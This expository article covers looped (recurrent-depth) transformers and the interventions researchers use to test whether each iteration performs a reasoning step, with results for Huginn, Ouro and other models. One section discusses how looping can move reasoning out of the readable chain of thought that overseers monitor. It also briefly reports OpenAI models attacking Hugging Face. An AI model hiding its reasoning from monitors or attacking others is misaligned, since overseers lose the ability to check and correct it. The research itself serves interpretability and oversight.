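# Intervening on the iterations of looped and recurrent-depth transformers

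## Looped transformers and the ways to intervene on an iteration

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth or depth-recurrent transformer, is a language model that sends its input through one block of layers several times, with the same weights each time, before it writes each token (a word or a piece of a word). The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, and several research groups have since released looped models with between one and four billion parameters. One pass through the block is an iteration. The model writes nothing between iterations, so its output alone does not reveal what each one contributes. Researchers therefore stop the loop early, run it for longer, skip iterations, add noise, or copy internal states from one run into another, and observe how the answer changes. These experiments investigate whether each iteration performs a step of reasoning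 or the loop settles on an answer that further iterations barely change.

### Layers, hidden states and the loop

An ordinary transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds its output to the vectors it received. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the last position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become probabilities for the next token.

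The vectors passing through a model are its hidden state. In a looped model, the hidden state of interest is the one passed from each iteration to the next, which has one vector per token position. For a prompt of 20 tokens and vectors of 5,280 numbers, this state contains 105,600 numbers, none of which appear in the output.

An ordinary model has separate weights for every layer, while a looped model reuses the weights of some layers. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model from July 2026 that runs a stack of 22 layers twice, so each token passes through 44 layers but the model stores weights for only 22. This reduces the memory needed for weights but saves little else. It takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers would, and each of the 44 layer applications still needs its own record of earlier tokens for attention.

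In its general form the design has three pieces. A prelude P, a few layers that run once, turns the prompt x into an embedded version e. The looped block F then updates the hidden state h for T iterations. A coda C, again a few layers that run once, turns the last hidden state into probabilities p:

e = P(x)

h(t+1) = F(h(t), e), for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1

p = C(h(T))

F does not depend on the iteration number t. Iterations 2 and 7 apply the same function, so any difference in their results must come from the hidden state they receive. If a loop goes through distinct stages of a calculation, h(t) must therefore contain some information about the current stage, which an experimenter can in principle find and change.

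### Re-read loops and carry loops

Not every model supplies e at every iteration. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, sort released models by this feature. A re-read loop supplies the embedded prompt again at each iteration, which is called input injection. A carry loop supplies it only once, as the starting state h(0), so later iterations have access only to what the hidden state preserves of it. The equation then simplifies to h(t+1) = F(h(t)).

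Huginn is the most studied re-read loop. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues introduced it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has two prelude layers, four looped layers and two coda layers, with 3.5 billion parameters in all. The loop starts from a random state. Each iteration concatenates the current state with e, and a learned matrix maps the result back to the model's normal width of 5,280 before the four looped layers process it. The block then rescales its output to keep the state from growing over many iterations. With 32 iterations, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

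Geiping and colleagues trained the model with a random number of iterations for each sequence, with a mean of about 32. Most draws fell below the mean, and a few were far above it. To save memory, they backpropagated through only the last eight iterations. They chose the random starting state and the repeated input because earlier work had found that these push a loop towards the same steady state wherever it starts, a property called path independence.

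Ouro is the standard example of a carry loop. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) released it in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* in two sizes, one with 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and the other with 2.6 billion in 48. It has no prelude or coda apart from the token embedding and the output matrix. The looped block is the whole stack, which the model runs four times, for a total of 96 layer applications in the smaller model and 192 in the larger.

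Ouro also has an exit gate, a small extra output that gives the probability of stopping after each iteration. The model takes its answer from the first iteration where the accumulated probability passes a user-set threshold. Raschka notes that the released code runs all the iterations anyway and uses the gate only to select among their outputs. During training, the model predicts the next token after every iteration, and the training objective averages the four prediction errors, weighted by the gate's probabilities. Another term in the objective stops the gate from putting all its weight on the last iteration. Training therefore pushes each iteration somewhat towards ending in a usable prediction.

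Olszowiec and colleagues tabulate these and several other released models:

| Model | Loop | Looped layers | Layers that run once | Trained depth (iterations) | Starting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (3.5B) | re-read | 4 | 2 + 2 | random, mean 32 | random |
| Rec-OLMo | re-read | 6 | 4 + 4 | random, mean 16 | random |
| Parcae-1.3B | re-read | 8 | 8 + 8 | random, mean 8 | random |
| Ouro-1.4B | carry | 24 | none | 4 | embedded prompt |
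| Ouro-2.6B | carry | 48 | none | 4 | embedded prompt |
| LoopUS-1.7B | carry | 25 | 2 + 1 | up to 20, with a halting gate | embedded prompt |

The amount of work in one iteration varies widely across the rows. An iteration is four layers in Huginn and 48 in the larger Ouro. An ordinary complete model might have 48 layers, so a good deal of reasoning could fit inside one such iteration.

### Why unwritten iterations matter

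Developers watch for misbehaviour in their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, reports the view of Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network that this text was one of the only ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Reasoning inside a loop leaves no such text. If each iteration performs a step, a model with more iterations can do more of its reasoning where nobody can check it. Much less is hidden if the loop mostly refines an answer the model already had after one pass. Ordinary transformers also compute a great deal between one token and the next, and the essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* relays the argument that a 32-layer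 model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. A looped model differs, however, in that its operator may be able to raise the number of iterations without adding weights.

The question reached the newspapers because of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. A few days earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* had reported that the model uses recurrent depth and would reveal less of its thinking as a result. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" and said the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This neither confirms nor rules out a loop, since, as Raschka points out, a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit that description. According to Kahn, Pachocki and colleagues also said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping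 to keep the written reasoning legible, which would amount to an admission that it uses looping. About a week after the release, Raschka thought a loop highly likely but had still found no official confirmation.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not mention looping. Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at the company, attributed this to more intelligent models and not to "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo. So a leading commercial model probably contains a loop, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown that the loop made it harder to monitor. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt observed that Pachocki's statement is compatible with a "dial", a number of iterations that is low at present and easy to increase. Whether increasing it would add any reasoning depends on what the iterations do.

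### Steps or a fixed point

According to the step hypothesis, each iteration performs one step of a procedure and passes the intermediate result to the next. Zhu and colleagues describe this as one common view of looped models, in which the successive hidden states form a "latent chain of thought".

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest theoretical support, proving that a looped transformer can simulate T steps of written reasoning with T iterations. The intuition is that written reasoning is already a loop, in which the model runs once, writes a token, and runs again with that token added to its input. A looped transformer can keep the result of each step in its hidden state instead of writing it down, and the hidden state can hold several such results at once.

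Saunshi and colleagues also trained small models on tasks that take many steps. When adding 32 three-digit numbers, a single layer run once got 0.0% of the answers right. The same layer looped 12 times got 99.6% right, compared with 100% for 12 separate layers with 12 times the parameters. In language models of up to a billion parameters, looping helped reasoning more than recall. Twelve layers looped twice scored 51.2 on a set of elementary reasoning tasks, compared with 47.5 for 24 separate layers, but scored only 9.3 on questions that test memorised facts, compared with 11.2 for the separate layers.

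The theorem shows what a loop can do with some setting of its weights, but it doesn't establish that a trained loop takes one step per iteration. Training searches for weights that predict text well, and it may find weights other than those in the proof if they predict as well or are easier to reach. In the released models, the training objective even tends to discourage taking one step per iteration. Huginn had to predict after a number of iterations that varied from one sequence to the next, so a procedure that gave its answer only at iteration 32 would have failed on most of the training data. Ouro had to predict the next token after each of its four iterations, including the first.

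Another of Saunshi and colleagues' tasks shows that accuracy alone cannot settle the matter either. The p-hop induction task is to take the last letter of a sequence, find where that letter occurred before, move to the letter that follows it there, and repeat this p times. One layer looped six times solved the task for p = 32 with 99.5% accuracy. At one hop per iteration, it would have made only six hops, but it could make all 32 by joining hops together, so that successive iterations cover 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of them. The model would still be following a procedure with steps, but not the steps a person would write down, and an experimenter who looked for the fifth hop after the fifth iteration would miss it.

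Under the fixed-point hypothesis, the early iterations produce a rough answer and the later ones only bring the hidden state closer to a fixed point, in smaller and smaller steps. A fixed point is a hidden state h* that a further iteration leaves unchanged, h* = F(h*, e). The idea comes from deep equilibrium models, which Shaojie Bai and colleagues introduced in 2019. Those models have no set number of layers. A numerical solver looks for h* directly, by whatever route is quickest, and the output depends on h* alone. Olszowiec and colleagues compare the training of re-read loops to this because it also encourages the model to arrive at the same token from any starting point.

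Suppose that, for a fixed e, each application of F shrinks the distance between any two states to at most c times its previous value, where c is below 1. Then each prompt has exactly one fixed point, every starting state leads to it, and after t iterations the remaining distance is at most c^t times the original. The transformer architecture doesn't guarantee this property, so a model that has it must have acquired it in training. A useful carry loop can't have this property over all states, because it has no e, and a single fixed point that attracted every state would give the same output for every prompt. If a carry loop settles, it must have many fixed points, and the prompt, as the starting state, must determine which one it reaches. This suggests that re-read loops tolerate damage better.

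A third possibility, between the two hypotheses, is that a loop takes the steps a problem needs and then stops changing the hidden state. A fixed-point loop also settles, so measuring how far released models settle could not by itself distinguish the two. They would differ in what they did before settling. The answer can also settle while the hidden state keeps changing, because many neighbouring states lead to the same token.

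### What an experimenter can change

The simplest interventions change the number of iterations. Truncating the loop means stopping early, after k iterations, and sending h(k) to the coda in place of the final state. Extending the loop means running it past its trained depth, the number of iterations used in training. A model is said to overthink if it loses accuracy when the loop runs for more iterations than are useful.

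Other interventions change the sequence of iterations while the loop keeps running. An experimenter can skip an iteration by passing its input on as its output, repeat one by applying it twice, or reorder the iterations by swapping two. In an ordinary transformer, these operations are informative because each layer has its own weights. When all iterations share their weights, skipping one gives the same computation as running one fewer, so experimenters can learn more by skipping layers within the block.

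The remaining interventions change the hidden state itself. Adding noise means adding random numbers to the state, at the start of the loop or partway through, usually in proportion to its size. If the answer stays the same, either later iterations corrected the error or the noise changed something that did not matter to the answer. Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, the donor run, and saves the hidden state after a chosen iteration. During a second run on a different prompt, the receiver, the experimenter replaces part of the hidden state with the matching part from the donor and lets the model finish. The part may be the vector at one token position or some of the directions within that vector; a transplant replaces the entire state. If the receiver's answer changes to the one that the donor's contents imply, then the model was using those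 contents.

Researchers also read hidden states without changing them, mainly with the logit lens and linear probes. The logit lens decodes an intermediate state into words using the model's own final normalisation and output matrix. This is an imperfect method in an ordinary transformer, because the output matrix never received middle-layer states during training. Olszowiec and colleagues argue that looped models avoid this problem, because every iteration ends at the same place in the network as the final one. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to recover a chosen quantity from the hidden state, such as the running total in a sum.

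Both methods show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, if a loop copied the first word of the prompt from state to state without using it, a probe for that word would score perfectly at every iteration, but patching in a different word would not change any answer. Either method can also miss information that the model does use, if the model stores it in a form that the output matrix or a linear classifier cannot decode.

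### Two toy loops

Two loops small enough to run by hand show how the same intervention can have different effects under different hypotheses. The first is the rule x ← x/2 + 1, starting from 0. It gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, halving the distance to the fixed point, 2, each time. Truncating it after 3 iterations therefore gives a slightly inaccurate version of the final answer. Extending it from 10 iterations to 20 changes the result by only about 0.002.

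If the loop runs for 10 iterations but x is set to 10 after the fifth, the remaining iterations give 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25. The effect of the change is now small, and a few more iterations would make it negligible. If the same change is made after iteration 9, only one iteration remains to reduce its effect, and the loop ends at 6. A late patch can therefore alter the output even when the loop isn't carrying out a sequence of steps, so experimenters need to vary the iteration at which they intervene.

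The 1 in this rule represents the injected prompt. If we call it e, the fixed point is 2e. A donor run with e = 3 converges toward 6 and reaches about 5.81 after five iterations. If we copy that value into a receiver with e = 1, five more iterations bring it to 2.12, close to the receiver's own fixed point of 2, because the rule uses the receiver's e at every iteration. In a carry version of the same loop, the state would be the pair (x, e), so a transplant would also copy the donor's e = 3, and the receiver would end near 6. Because the same arithmetic gives opposite outcomes in the two experiments, it is risky to compare transplants in Huginn directly with transplants in Ouro.

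The second toy loop follows arrows on a map. The question is where a walk of four hops from node 3 ends, and the route is 3→11→6→2→9. The state holds the current node and the number of hops left, and one iteration makes one hop:

(3, 4) → (11, 3) → (6, 2) → (2, 1) → (9, 0)

Truncating this loop after 2 iterations gives 6, which is exactly halfway through the walk but useless as an approximation to 9. Because the weights are the same at every iteration, the loop needs a record of its progress, which the counter provides. When the counter reaches zero, the rule stops changing the state, so running more iterations still gives 9. Without a counter, the loop would overthink, stepping past the answer on a fifth iteration.

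Another walk on the same map, 5→8→1→4→7, can serve as the donor. Its state after two iterations is (1, 2). If the experimenter copies this state into the first walk after its second iteration, the model finishes the donor's walk and answers 7. The state does not move back towards 9. If the experimenter instead copies the donor's earlier state, (8, 3), at the same point, the two remaining iterations lead to (4, 1) and the loop stops one hop short, at 4. With one more iteration, it reaches 7. A model that needed exactly one extra iteration in this case would be hard to explain under the fixed-point hypothesis.

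If the walk runs for eight iterations, it also illustrates the intermediate case, in which four hops are followed by four idle iterations. During the idle iterations, its state is as constant as that of any loop at a fixed point. But if the experimenter overwrites (9, 0) with (7, 0) after iteration 6, the answer is 7 however many iterations follow, whereas the halving loop would have drifted back to 2. A hidden state can stop changing without tending to return when displaced, and only an intervention reveals whether it would return.

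## Stopping the loop early and running it longer in Huginn and Ouro

An experimenter can stop the loop early or run it longer for a model's whole answer, giving every token the same number of iterations, and then plot accuracy against that number. Huginn's accuracy rises and then stays level, even at 1,024 iterations. Ouro's peaks at about four iterations and, on arithmetic word problems, falls almost to zero by 20.

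### Where Huginn levels off

Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn at fixed iteration counts on a range of benchmarks. The four below are multiple-choice tests on which guessing scores 25%. The software picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability, so the model doesn't write anything.

| Accuracy (%) by number of iterations | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 47.1 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
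| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 29.3 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 24.1 | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 23.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

Huginn came close to its final score on SciQ, which mostly needs recall, after 8 iterations. On MMLU it was still near chance after 8 iterations and improved only between 8 and 16. The gain was larger on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems for which the model writes out its reasoning. Huginn solved none of these problems with one iteration. With 32 iterations it solved 34.8% under strict scoring, which requires the answer in a set format, and 42.1% under flexible scoring, which takes the last number in the text.

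The number of iterations needed for accuracy to level off depends on the prompt as well as the task. On ARC-Challenge, it was 8 to 12 when the prompt contained only the question, about 20 when it also contained one worked example, and about 32 when it contained 25 to 50. This result doesn't favour either hypothesis, because the loop could need more steps to work through more material, but a loop that converges to a fixed point can also converge more slowly on some inputs than on others.

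Huginn's accuracy changes little beyond 32 iterations. Geiping and colleagues ran ARC-Challenge at 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 iterations and got between 37.0% and 37.6% each time, compared with 37.9% at 32 in the same series. They attribute the differences to noise and conclude that the model has learned a "genuinely stable iterative algorithm". ARC-Challenge is a fairly easy test of stability, though, because the model writes no text in which small errors could build up. Their tests with written answers stop at 64 iterations, where a version of Huginn with averaged weights scored 47.2% on GSM8K, compared with 46.9% at 32.

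### Huginn without written reasoning

On GSM8K, the model writes out its working, and later tokens can use the intermediate results in that text. A 100-token solution at 32 iterations per token takes 3,200 iterations, so the scores don't show that 32 iterations are enough to solve a word problem.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) instructed Huginn to give only the final answer, without written reasoning. It then solved 3.11% of the GSM8K problems with 4 iterations, 4.47% with 8, 4.78% with 16 and 4.93% with 32. Going from 4 iterations to 32 thus raised the number of correct answers from 41 to 65 out of 1,319. From 32 to 256 iterations, the score stayed between 4.62% and 4.93%. With written reasoning, Lu and colleagues report scores of 24.87% (strict) and 38.13% (flexible). They attribute these scores to a run with 64 iterations, whereas Geiping and colleagues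 report the same two numbers for 32, but in either case Huginn scored far higher with written reasoning than without it.

So extra iterations are a poor substitute for written steps in Huginn, though the loop might still take some steps. Huginn is weak at arithmetic without written working, and answered only 19% of sums such as (9 + 8) × 2 correctly, so it could take one or two hidden steps and still fail a problem that needs five.

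The result suggests another explanation for the steep GSM8K curve with written reasoning. If a solution has 100 tokens, every one must be right, and errors are independent, then a model that gets each token right 99% of the time gets 37% of solutions right, and one that gets each token right 99.9% of the time gets 90% right. More iterations could therefore raise the score a great deal by making each written token slightly more reliable, without any loop performing a longer piece of reasoning.

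### Ouro's peak at four iterations

*Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts*, an undated set of research files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a test of Ouro-1.4B at 1 to 20 iterations. The model always output its most probable next token, up to 1,024 tokens for GSM8K and 2,048 for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Accuracy (%) by number of iterations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
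|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 20.3 | 63.5 | 75.9 | 79.0 | 74.2 | 70.7 | 59.1 | 42.5 | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| MATH-500 | 24.4 | 61.2 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 72.0 | 67.0 | 53.4 | 28.6 | – | – |

Both curves peak at four iterations, the depth used in training, and neither has a plateau. By 20 iterations the model repeats itself and doesn't stop writing, so the extra iterations harm its general text generation as well as its arithmetic.

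The developers' own results support the position of the peak. Zhu and colleagues report 78.92% on GSM8K at four iterations, about one fewer correct answer than in the sweep. Their MATH-500 score is much higher, 82.4% against 73.2%, perhaps because of a different scoring method or token limit. They did not publish a GSM8K sweep, but they tested other benchmarks at 1 to 8 iterations. On MMLU, Ouro-1.4B scored 41.2% with one iteration, 67.5% with four and 64.5% with eight. The larger Ouro-2.6B barely declined on HellaSwag, from 79.6% with four iterations to 79.5% with eight.

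The decline can be much steeper in the Thinking versions of Ouro, which Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned to write long chains of reasoning. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level science and mathematics problems, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking scored 19.0% with one iteration, 76.4% with four and 39.3% with eight. Errors have more room to accumulate in long answers than in multiple-choice ones, but this can't fully explain the drop, because Ouro-1.4B-Thinking also writes long answers and fell only from 71.6% to 66.8% between four and eight iterations.

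Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro with eight iterations for the first 3 trillion tokens, then cut this to four for the remaining 4.7 trillion because training had become unstable. In the GSM8K sweep, accuracy falls by about 2 points per iteration between four and eight iterations, and by about 7 between eight and twelve. The model may have kept some ability to run for eight iterations from early training, although a sweep of one finished model can't establish that.

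### Overthinking and the depth used in training

Olszowiec and colleagues trace the term "overthinking" to 2019 work by Kaya and colleagues on stopping ordinary networks at an earlier layer. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), Bansal, Emam and colleagues applied the term to networks that repeat a block. They trained small image-processing networks on easy puzzles for up to 30 iterations, then ran them longer on harder ones. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes could solve 13×13 mazes, but some lost this ability completely when the loop continued.

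Bansal and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, which they called recall, was to supply the puzzle again at every iteration, as re-read loops now do with the prompt. The second was to run the network for a random number of iterations, treat the result as a new starting state, and train the network to reach the solution after a further random number. Because the number of earlier iterations varied randomly, the network had less opportunity to learn behaviour specific to a particular iteration. With both remedies, networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved about 97% of 59×59 mazes and kept their accuracy as the loop continued. With recall alone, they solved 83%.

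Overthinking still occurs in newer models. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026), TRM, a small looped model, solved 62.2% of a set of hard Sudokus at its best depth and 58.1% at four times that depth. A second model, which carries a running summary of its earlier outputs, kept improving over the same range and reached 90.9%.

Huginn has input injection and was trained with random iteration counts, while Ouro has neither, so comparing the two cannot show which of these prevents the collapse. Experiments on much smaller models can separate the two factors, and they show that input injection alone does not prevent overthinking. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, trained two-layer looped transformers to follow a table of rules. Each of 32 symbols moves an imaginary machine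 from one state to another, and the model must give the machine's state and output after the last symbol. All of these models receive the input again at every iteration. Those trained to answer at exactly iteration 32 were 100% correct there, 60.8% correct at iteration 33 and 22.3% correct at iteration 64.

Training at random depths made models much more accurate when they ran past their training depth. Zhou and colleagues compared models trained to answer 32-symbol problems at iteration 36 with models trained to answer them at a random iteration from 32 to 40, which gives the same average. At iteration 64, the fixed-depth models scored 30.0% and the random-depth models 85.6%, though the random-depth models scored lower at iteration 36 itself, 87.3% against 94.0%. A procedure adapted from Bansal and colleagues, which also varied the depth but cut off the training signal before it passed back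 through all the iterations, did worse. Two of its three models never learned the task properly, and the third lost most of its accuracy by iteration 96. When Zhou and colleagues kept the same random depths but let the signal pass back through all the iterations, all three models learned the task and still scored 97.9% at iteration 64. In this setting, the benefit came from varying the depth, and cutting off the training signal made the results worse.

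A model trained at random depths has to keep an answer once it has one, while a model trained at one depth doesn't, because nothing after the last iteration affects the training loss. This would explain both Huginn's long plateau and Ouro's decline.

### Errors that earlier tokens pass on

Stopping the loop early can affect later tokens as well as the current one. Attention uses vectors, called keys and values, that the model stored for earlier tokens. In Ouro's standard setup, each iteration uses the vectors stored by the same iteration, so if the text were identical, iteration 2 would compute the same result whether or not iterations 3 and 4 followed. But a model that stops after two iterations will sometimes write a different token. Every later token depends on that token and its stored vectors, so one early mistake can spoil the rest of a solution. Olszowiec and colleagues instead read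 each iteration's prediction in complete runs, and they note that their method leaves out this effect.

Zhu and colleagues showed how much the stored vectors matter while trying to save memory. They ran Ouro-1.4B for all four iterations per token, but while it wrote its answer they kept only one iteration's vectors for attention to use. The model scored 78.85% on GSM8K with the fourth iteration's vectors but only 18.73% with the first's, slightly below the 20.3% it reaches in the sweep with a single iteration. Part of this loss might come from giving later iterations vectors of an unfamiliar kind, but the fourth iteration's vectors are just as unfamiliar to the first three iterations, and using them barely lowered the score.

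The same problem can arise when each token stops at its own time. Geiping and colleagues tested several stopping rules on the version of Huginn with averaged weights, which scored 46.6% on GSM8K without early stopping. Later tokens used the deepest vectors available for each earlier token. When each token stopped once its predicted probabilities barely changed, the model scored between 44.4% and 45.9%, depending on the threshold. When each token stopped once its most probable prediction no longer changed, the model scored 41.9% with a threshold of 10 and 26.5% with a threshold of 5. These runs do not show how much wrong tokens and poor stored vectors each contributed to the lower scores.

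Zhou and colleagues did separate them, since their model reads a fixed sequence and generates no text that could contain errors. Its answer for symbol 1 first appears at iteration 1, for symbol 2 at iteration 2, and so on. They froze the hidden state at each position as soon as the right answer appeared there, while later positions continued to update. Even in models that normally keep their answers, accuracy on the last symbol fell from 100% to between 4% and 6%. Accuracy did not fall when they froze each position four iterations later. So a hidden state can give the right answer before later positions can use it, and a truncated run may fail for that reason even when its individual predictions look finished.

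### What the shape of a curve can establish

Accuracy would rise with more iterations whether the loop performs steps or approaches a fixed point, because it needs enough iterations to finish the steps or get close to the fixed point. Ouro's gains on GSM8K shrink from 43 points for the second iteration to 3 for the fourth. This could be because the loop converges, or because most problems need two steps and only a few need four.

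A plateau is equally ambiguous, because accuracy can level off simply because the loop has finished its steps, as in some of the small models of Zhou and colleagues. They trained one model to give the right answer at all 32 positions and another to give it only at the last. Both handled one symbol per iteration, but at iteration 64 the first still had 94.3% accuracy, while the second had fallen to 22.3%. Accuracy beyond the trained depth therefore reflects what training required the model to keep, and is weak evidence of how it reached the answer.

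The collapse shows that Ouro-1.4B had not reached a stable fixed point by its fourth iteration, because sixteen more iterations would then have left its answers unchanged. Olszowiec and colleagues, who also found that the base models predict text best at iteration 3 or 4, conclude that Ouro has learned "a four-step pipeline". The evidence for the number four is stronger than the evidence for distinct steps. A loop that starts at 0 and adds 0.5 at every iteration would reach a correct answer of 2 after four iterations and overshoot to 10 after twenty, but it has no distinct stages or intermediate results. Ouro's hidden state could similarly drift through a region that gives good answers.

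To test what the plateau meant in their maze networks, Bansal and colleagues waited until a network had solved its maze, after 50 iterations, then replaced its hidden state with one from a different maze and let the loop continue. Networks with recall returned to the solution of their own maze, so the loop was actively returning to the plateau state rather than merely running out of steps there. Huginn's accuracy at 1,024 iterations is compatible with either explanation.

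## Decoding each iteration into words

Accuracy curves show when a model's answers become good, but not what the hidden state contains before then. Researchers have therefore decoded the hidden state into words after every iteration and looked for intermediate results. If a model computes 2 × 3 + 1 step by step over its iterations, 6 should become readable before 7, but in Huginn it doesn't. In most other released models, the token the model will write is usually already the most probable after a single iteration.

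### Two lenses on Huginn

Lu and colleagues treated Huginn as one long stack. At 16 iterations the stack has 68 layers, with the four looped layers (R1 to R4) repeated 16 times. They decoded the output of these layers at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to write its answer, and they did it in two ways. For a hidden state s and the output matrix W, the logit lens gives each token a score z:

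z = norm(s) · W

The coda lens first sends the state through the coda C, as the model itself does at the end of a normal run:

z = norm(C(norm(s))) · W

Lu and colleagues asked Huginn to add three one-digit numbers and give only the answer. On the first 100 questions, they tracked the rank of the token that Huginn eventually output, where rank 1 is the most probable token. In an ordinary transformer, the logit lens usually shows a rough guess in the early layers, which later layers refine smoothly. In Huginn, the rank swung up and down every four layers, and which layers were readable depended on the lens. Under the logit lens, R1, R2 and R3 decoded largely to digits and minus signs, and R4 to noise. Under the coda lens, nearly all of R4's top five tokens were digits or minus signs, and almost none of R1's and R2's were. In one example, the same R4 state decoded to "inc", "unity", "friendships",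 "igne" and "impulse" under the logit lens and to 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 under the coda lens.

Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 differs because its output feeds both R1 in the next iteration and the coda. Huginn's training supports using the coda lens on R4 only, because the coda was trained on R4's output, after many different numbers of iterations, but never on R1's. When the coda lens decodes R1 to "answer" and "clarification", the words may come from this mismatch rather than from the model's computation.

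The logit lens predicts Huginn's output poorly throughout the loop. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) found that on chat prompts, the lens gives the token Huginn outputs next a probability of only 2% to 4.5% in most of the loop, compared with 47% after the coda. On these prompts, the probability peaks after R4, the layer that decoded to noise in the arithmetic test, so the noise may be specific to arithmetic prompts or to the position just before the answer. In either case, the oscillation repeats in every iteration. It reflects the different roles of the four layers within an iteration and is not evidence that different iterations perform different steps.

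### Sixty-seven sums

Lu and colleagues compared iterations by following one layer per lens through the loop, R3 for the logit lens and R4 for the coda lens. They chose 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, as in 2 × 3 + 1. After each iteration they recorded the rank of both digits, with the word "the" as a baseline. If the loop worked through the steps in order, the 6 would rise in rank first and the 7 some iterations later.

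Instead, both digits rose quickly and together in the first few iterations. Lu and colleagues describe the final result as consistently ahead, which is hard to reconcile with their report that the two ranks changed places at about iteration 6 in most examples. They suggest the model may have been re-evaluating the final result in light of the intermediate one, but did not test this.

The test uses the word "the" as its baseline, which limits what it can show. Once Huginn predicts that a digit comes next, all ten digits should become more probable, whether or not they play a part in the sum. An unrelated digit could have revealed this effect as a baseline. Without that comparison, neither the good rank of the 6 nor the simultaneous rise shows whether Huginn computed the 6.

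Lu and colleagues also looked only at the last position. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) cites and partly reproduces work reporting that ordinary transformers often find the intermediate result of a two-part question at an earlier token, before the last position completes the second part. In a question such as (5 + 1) + 1, the model has everything it needs to compute the 6 at the closing bracket. Huginn could compute the 6 there and fetch it later through attention, in which case a lens on the last position might show only the 7.

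The sample is also small and easy. Huginn gets only 19% of these questions right, and the 67 that remain after selection have one-digit results, which a model could have memorized or could compute in a single iteration. Lu and colleagues didn't train probes, which can detect information that doesn't decode into words, or patch any states, which they name as a next experiment. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses Ouro's hidden states to predict whether an answer will be correct before the model commits to one. In a small model that follows a permutation, probes find steps that the logit lens often misses. Lu and colleagues' result is evidence against a simple kind of step-by-step loop, in which each intermediate result can be decoded at the last position before the next step begins. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* mentions an unreviewed report of the same negative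 result for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking.

In *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour BlueDot Impact project, von Busch (2026) gave Huginn the sum 732 + 359 and read R4 through the coda lens after each of 32 iterations. For the third digit of the answer, 1091, the top token was 0 until iteration 22 and 9 from iteration 23, so stopping after 16 iterations would have produced the wrong digit. Without the carry from the ones column, that digit would have been 8, not 0, so adding the carry doesn't explain the change. On a short logic puzzle, too, probability gradually shifted to the correct answer. These are single examples, and von Busch doesn't count how often such corrections occur.

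### How soon the top token stops changing

Olszowiec and colleagues measured when the top token stops changing in eight models. Each model wrote answers to mathematics problems, simple sums, and a mix of harmful and harmless requests, always choosing the most probable next token. They then decoded every iteration at every position through the model's own output path, which in Huginn amounts to the coda lens on R4. They define a token's decision iteration as the first iteration from which the top token stays the same until the end of the loop. If the top tokens over six iterations are 18, 19, 18, 19, 19, 19, the decision iteration is 4.

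The table gives the range over the four sets of prompts. Its second column counts the layers a token passes through by the end of the first iteration, including the prelude and coda.

| Model | Layers in a one-iteration pass | Iterations run | Answer tokens decided at iteration 1 | Iteration by which 90% are decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 24 | 6 | 70–85% | 2–5 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 24 | 6 | 61–83% | 2–4 |
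| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 6 | 83–92% | 1–2 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 48 | 6 | 73–90% | 2–3 |
| Parcae-1.3B | 24 | 8 | 85–90% | 2–3 |
| Rec-OLMo | 14 | 16 | 83–93% | 1–2 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 28 | 20 | 29–36% | 2 |
| Huginn | 8 | 16 | 28–42% | 8–11 |

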